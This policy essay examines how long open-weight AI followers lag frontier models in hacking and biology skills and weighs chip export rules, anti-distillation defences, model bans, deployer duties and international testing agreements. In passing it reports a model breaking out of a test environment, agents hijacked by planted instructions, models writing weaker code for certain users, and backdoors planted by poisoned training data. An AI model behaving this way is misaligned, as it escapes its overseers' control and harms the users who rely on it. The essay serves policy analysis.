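Other tests show a larger gap. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 was far less reliable than Mythos Preview. AISI's July comparison of open-weight models came too early to include GLM-5.3. An attacker who wants one browser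 exploit has therefore lost little by waiting for an open model, but one who wants to take over a whole network unaided may still have lost a lot.

Irregular's testers had planted flaws in open-source programs, and they also found that code GLM-5.3 had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered program with the original it memorized, but this doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, however, and Anthropic's researchers did find previously unknown browser flaws with GLM-5.3.

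Some critics doubt that Anthropic's restriction kept much from attackers. The security company AISLE took code from Anthropic's published examples and showed it to eight other models, including a very small open one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight spotted the memory error that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. But AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search by giving the models the faulty function. On a second example, an open model from Alibaba classified the faulty code as safe. The experiment shows that the ability to recognize a flaw had spread before April, but it is much weaker evidence about whether other models could search millions of lines of code and produce a tested attack.

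In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a more damaging complaint, that the restrictions denied Mythos to cyber defenders just as open-weight models were giving attackers a nearly comparable tool. He expects criminals to rent out such models, as they already trade in malware. Access through Glasswing went mostly to large firms with good security teams, while small hospitals and water companies had to hope that those firms would fix the software they all use. Wider access would have helped more defenders, but it would also have made it easier for an attacker to gain access. A small group can do much of the work of securing shared software, such as browsers and operating systems, for everyone, but it can't fix a hospital's own badly configured network.

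### Why biology is harder

Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The defences she lists include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens.

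Most of these defences take longer to put in place than a software fix. A browser maker can send an update to millions of computers overnight. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19, one of the fastest ever developed, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its first authorization, and health services then had to vaccinate people one at a time. A six-month lag could be long enough to stockpile masks but not to develop a universal flu vaccine. For the slow defences, early warning matters far more than the lag, because work that takes five years has to begin long before any model has the skill.

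Partial success is also worth less against biological attacks than against hacking. An update installed on three-quarters of computers protects most of their owners from the attack it blocks. Screening DNA orders is another weakest-link problem, because if only three-quarters of suppliers do it, a determined buyer goes to one of the others. A vaccine is a best-shot good in that only one group has to invent it, but someone still has to make and deliver enough doses. A delay that would be useful against hacking could therefore leave people almost as exposed to a biological attack as before.

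### What would make a delay worthless

A delay has no value if the capability is already public, as it may have been when the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Theft of the leader's weights can cut a delay short. A rule on new models also can't delay the discovery of a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises.

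Defenders also can't use the lag to prepare if a leader withholds a dangerous capability and tells nobody that it exists. A duty to report what a model can do may then be worth more than a duty to withhold the capability, even though reporting slows nobody. In the formula, secrecy makes *W* negative and can cancel all of *L*.

A delay may still have some value when defenders can't finish their work in time. If a capability leads to ten serious attacks a year, a six-month delay prevents about five even if nobody prepares. This modest gain has to be weighed against the benefits lost by people who would have used the model well. The gain is smaller if attackers postpone their attacks until the delay ends.

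Toner is most pessimistic about a world where AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, alongside economic and political upheaval. Each threat might come with a six-month buffer, but the same engineers and officials would have to deal with all of them at once. She does not extend her argument to loss of control. She has much less confidence that societies could adapt to it, because they have long experience with dangerous tools reaching bad people but none with machines more capable than humans. Extra time reduces the risk of losing control mainly if the leading developer uses it to make its own system safer.

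## Measures that reach the followers

Governments can slow followers down, which gives defenders more time, and can also try to make followers more careful. A developer with fewer chips takes longer to build a model that helps hackers, but the finished model helps them just as much. Testing the model and leaving hacking practice out of its training makes it less dangerous, even without delaying its release.

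| Measure | Whom it reaches | Does it slow followers? | Does it make them more careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Developers that depend on American chips | Yes | No |
| Defences against distillation | Developers that train on leaders' answers | Yes | No |
| Bans on models or limits on hosts | Users and hosting companies in one country | Little | Only if passing a test lifts the ban |
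| Duties on deployers | Businesses in one country, whoever built their model | No | Indirectly, through what customers demand |
| Controls by the follower's government | All developers in that country | Possibly | Yes, if they cover dangerous skills |
| International agreements | Developers in every country that joins | If they limit speed | If they require tests |

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

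The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule against this practice in November 2026, effective November 19. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule also covers Macau and some 20 other places under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese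 if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts too.

A chip's TPP is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

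At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over four months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit therefore hinders large pre-training runs much more than later training that adapts an existing model, including training an open-weight model to hack.

BIS tried to anticipate some ways around the limit. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share work over a network count as one, and a data centre needs permission to start serving Chinese customers with chips it already owns. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when somebody else uses the rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company.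 Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS guidance from December 1 gives the deadline as February 17, 2027, according to VOA, and the bureau will decide applications case by case. Much of the rule's effect therefore depends on decisions BIS has yet to make.

Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Smugglers avoid these checks. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though the company has defended its compliance. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes bills in Congress that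 would, among other things, have the Commerce Department track where chips end up.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that export controls did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which the House passed in January. It now says its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

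Some of the costs fall on countries that train no frontier models. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Shares in two Malaysian companies that help build data centres fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Malaysia has attracted about 386 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021.

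### Reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The best evidence that these measures slow followers comes from unnamed people close to two companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from late November, reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, that month and missed the date. One source said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

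The chip rule can't explain much of Zhipu's delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week when the story appeared. The source attributed the delay partly to leaders' defences against distillation. Moonshot's estimate is a worst case, since BIS may license some of its suppliers. Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe, although the American rule applies there too.

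If Moonshot took twice as long between releases, its average lag would grow but not double. Suppose each new flagship matches the leaders' models of six months earlier. If Moonshot releases one every six months, its best model is between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. If it releases one every 12 months, its best model is between six and 18 months behind, or 12 on average, which is three months more. The average lag would grow by more if Moonshot also had too little computing power to get as close to the leaders as before, and by less if it released good updates between flagships.

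Zhipu has already tried such an update. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, chip limits will hold Zhipu back less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

Huawei's chips are the main long-term alternative to Nvidia's. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on rented Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its processors. It is not yet clear whether those systems can stay reliable through a long training run, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks switching to Huawei could leave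 Chinese companies less exposed to foreign restrictions. The United States may therefore gain time now but lose influence over Chinese developers later.

A shortage of chips gives a developer no reason to test its models. BIS could in principle provide one by licensing computing power only for companies that test their models for hacking and biology skills before publishing the weights. But BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing chip restrictions, not improving safety practices.

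### Making distillation harder

Leading developers can make their models harder to copy without waiting for a new law. They can close accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train another model (distillation), check who their customers are, and hide their models' reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI reported that it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

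Chan expects these defences to have an effect sooner than the chip rule. Developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, so losing access to them delays the smaller updates between flagship models, whereas losing computing power delays the large pre-training runs that flagships need. The Business Times' sources say the defences have already slowed Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

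One of those sources also said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If so, a follower can learn from whichever good model has the poorest defences, and two companies gain only limited time by protecting their models while two others don't. The leading companies want to cooperate against distillation but worry that doing so could break competition law. They have asked Congress for a safe harbour, which would protect them from antitrust penalties when they work together on such threats.

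Nobody has measured how much time good defences would gain. In Gan's simulations, halving what a follower learns from the leader adds about three months to a 12-month catch-up time, but this is only a rough guide. A follower that can no longer copy may put more effort into its own research. It would then depend less on the leaders, so a later slowdown by them would hold it back less.

Protecting a model from copying can also make it less useful to honest customers. A company that hides its model's reasoning to prevent copying also hides it from programmers checking an answer and from outside researchers looking for signs of deception.

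### Banning models and restricting hosts

The White House is considering action against Chinese models and prefers targeted bans to a general one, giving national security as its reason, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

A ban works much better at protecting people from a model they use than at protecting the public from someone who uses the model to do harm. In a 2025 test that the Manhattan Institute describes, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to be hijacked into following malicious instructions that someone had planted in their path. In June 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the American government.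 A government office that bans these models avoids both problems, because its staff have good reason to obey the ban.

Criminals have no such reason. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). An American ban could stop American companies from hosting that model, but it would not remove the copies that hackers already had or stop a host in another country from offering the model.

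A government that banned a model by name would have to decide whether to ban the models derived from it. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that other people have made from Alibaba's Qwen. Some differ from the original by only a few adjustments and a new name. Banning them all would stop much harmless work, while exempting them would let anyone avoid the ban by modifying the model slightly.

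Blocking a website does not necessarily stop distribution either. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41% of downloads from it, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China. So Chinese developers can still reach foreign users through a site their own government blocks. The 41% figure doesn't show how many people in China get around the block to download models, which would be better evidence about what an American ban could achieve.

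Rules for hosting companies are more promising for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. A host could check its customers' identities, refuse accounts that show signs of misuse, or decline to offer versions with the refusals removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the harm from publishing such versions outweighs their value to researchers. The chip rule already pushes data centres to find out who owns their customers, though a data centre can confirm that a customer isn't Chinese without learning much about whether it is a criminal.

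A ban gives a follower a reason to be careful only if the follower can get it lifted. If the US government said it would allow Kimi K4 once the model passed a published set of security tests, Moonshot might make changes to pass them. Moonshot would not have that incentive under a permanent ban on Chinese models.

### Duties on deployers and users

Rules on deployers, the businesses that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to customers, can apply whoever built the model. If a law requires a doctor to check every AI diagnosis, a hospital has the same duty whether it uses Claude or its own version of Qwen, and can't avoid it by switching to an unregulated developer. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to uses that it classes as high-risk. A company that screens job applicants with AI, for example, will have to keep the system's logs and assign a person to oversee it.

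Duties on deployers work best against accidents and harms that grow with use. In the earlier example, halving the rate of harm from leaders' models alone reduced total harm from 120 units to 80. A duty on deployers that halved the rate for every model would reduce it to 60. But it would not protect people who use a chatbot at home with no business in between.

Deployers can also pass the pressure on to developers. A bank that has to pay for losses caused by a hijacked agent will want to know how easily its model can be hijacked, and a publisher that can't answer may lose the sale. Publishers can meet that demand without closing their models. In CAISI's 2025 test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

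To enforce duties on deployers, regulators would have to supervise thousands of businesses instead of a handful of developers, and most of those businesses know much less about AI. A small clinic can make sure a doctor reads the model's advice, but it can't search billions of weights for a hidden flaw. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular signal. Duties on deployers are therefore most useful for things that deployers control, such as human checks, backups, access to sensitive data and reporting failures.

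Laws against harmful uses of AI do little to stop deliberate misuse, because someone planning an attack ignores them. Breaking into a network is already a crime, whichever model the attacker uses. Requirements on the businesses an attacker needs can do more. For example, a law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders would cover all buyers, whether they had help from a leader's model, a follower's model or no model.

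### China's draft export controls

China's government can bind Chinese developers that would rather lose business in the US or EU than follow the rules there. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that include 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban the export of some and require a licence for others.

The most important entry for followers requires a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture. It applies if the model meets any one of three criteria:

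- the developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world when the export takes place.

The compute criterion is the same as California's and, on its own, would not have covered any Chinese model. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that, as of October 20, the most compute-intensive Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The parameter criterion covered four: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It would also cover the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Parameter count is easier to check than training compute, but a developer could avoid the criterion by staying just below two trillion parameters.

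The ranking criterion is the broadest and the vaguest. A model could qualify by ranking highly on overall performance, a specialized skill, usage, training efficiency or safety. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. GLM-5.3 is too small to meet the parameter criterion, but it might qualify through a hacking leaderboard. A small model could need a licence solely because it did unusually well on safety tests.

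Other entries restrict dangerous capabilities directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence if it passed certain benchmarks. None of the AI entries Akin lists covers AI that helps with biological weapons, although the biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of some techniques for modifying disease-causing microbes.

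The draft is much less strict about publishing weights than these entries suggest. Technology that is already public is exempt. For restricted AI technology, the commerce ministry told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the exporter files. Serving a restricted model to foreigners through an app or an API (which lets other companies' software use the model) would not count as exporting it, but installing it on a foreign customer's own servers would. If the ministry applies the draft this way, Moonshot could publish a model worldwide with an automatic licence, but might need an ordinary licence to install the same model on a foreign bank's servers.

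This makes sense as a way to protect Chinese technology while keeping China's open models popular. As a safety measure it is backwards, because the bank's copy is much easier to control than a public one. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI, as saying it remains unclear how automatic approval would work in practice. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive, which could leave less time for testing.

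The consultation ended on November 15. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Only the duty to register exports of the listed technologies in advance is already in force, since October 16. Registration shows the government what is leaving the country, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, stresses that it is not a licence requirement.

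Even so, Ding and Anderson report that recent models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are weaker at offensive hacking and better at defence. Tencent reduced Hy4's offensive abilities before releasing the model in November, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship model private.

This is the best available evidence that a measure can make followers more careful as well as slower, but it doesn't show that the draft caused the change. Zhipu had delayed GLM-5.3's weights two months before the draft appeared. China's economic planning agency also announced in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. The companies had their own reasons too, since hackers were using DeepSeek's model and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AISI, though it did not attack anyone. Alibaba may have kept its weights private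 mainly to earn more from them.

Independent testers would also need to confirm that the new models are worse at hacking. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive hacking material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

### Agreements and what inspectors would have to detect

The American government could ask Beijing to require Chinese developers to test their models. After a summit in Beijing in 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. American media had reported that the summit's agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

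Loke and Casper propose that the United States and China start with open-weight models. They suggest a working group of technical and policy experts that would share concerns, then agree on standards for high-risk models and perhaps on capabilities that no developer should release. Both governments want open models to succeed, and a serious attack using one could turn the public in both countries against open models. The two sides would also have some testing experience to share, since CAISI already tests Chinese models and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

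Their strongest argument is that each country could verify the other's compliance. If China promised that its companies would publish only models that refuse certain requests, American testers could download each new model and check whether it refuses them, without visiting a Chinese data centre or trusting a Chinese report. Chinese testers could do the same with American open models.

However, testing published weights can reveal a violation only after it is irreversible. To prevent violations, the agreement would need a waiting period in which foreign testers had access to a model before its weights were released, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. Testing also can't prove that a model has no backdoors, and it doesn't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

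An agreement to limit training would require a different kind of inspection. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. The chips, servers and cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a government that monitors power use and chip sales. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power consumption. Even with this information, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

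A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need fewer than 1,000 H100s over the same 100 days and little more than one megawatt of power, which many ordinary data centres use. Inspectors are therefore more likely to detect leaders' training runs than those of efficient followers. Stricter limits would cover smaller runs but also bring far more data centres under inspection. Limits on using AI for AI research would be even harder to check, because an agent improving a training method looks much like an agent doing any other programming.

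Attempts to slow Chinese developers can also make an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign ministry said that the November chip rule went against the two countries' common understanding, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But the rule could also give American negotiators something to offer, such as licences for rented chips in return for testing before release. That trade would delay Chinese developers less in return for some added care, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how well each side could check the tests.

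### Do these measures protect the leaders' market?

Almost everything that slows Chinese developers also helps the American companies they compete with. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned officials about Chinese open-weight models while those models were undercutting their prices. Loke told Tom's Hardware that the timing of calls to slow frontier development was "very suspicious", though she believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let the leading companies form a "safety cartel". He prefers rules made by public authorities, like the EU's, and thinks shutting Chinese AI out of the market completely would be a mistake.

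Opponents of regulation have interests too. In 2026, many large technology companies backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. According to The Decoder, most of the backers have a business interest in these models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many backers want to weaken Anthropic's and OpenAI's hold on the market. OpenAI also signed the letter, although the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

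A company's profit motive is a good reason to check its claims about a risk, but the risk may still be real. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 has support from Epoch AI, which sells no competing model. Anthropic's claims about distillation still rest mostly on its own records.

Motives matter more when governments choose between measures. A ban that names Chinese models protects American companies even from a harmless competitor. Requiring every model above a certain level of hacking skill to pass the same tests protects those companies much less and deals with the danger more directly. This requirement would sometimes restrict American open models too, and whether its supporters accept that is a fair test of whether they care about the risk.

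The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring leading companies to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule in return for using the antitrust safe harbour to cooperate on safety and on preventing distillation. Independent evaluators would judge the risks before each release. Customers would have American alternatives to Qwen and DeepSeek, and competition among companies hosting the models would keep prices low.

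The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. They must be good enough to draw customers away from Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the companies' best products not to reveal their secrets. A new American model that was better at hacking than any public one would shorten the delay that the safe harbour is meant to protect. The trade works if companies can publish models that write better software and resist hijacking without also being better at attacks. Programming and hacking skills overlap so much that evaluators would often have to decide how much hacking ability to accept for the sake of better programming.
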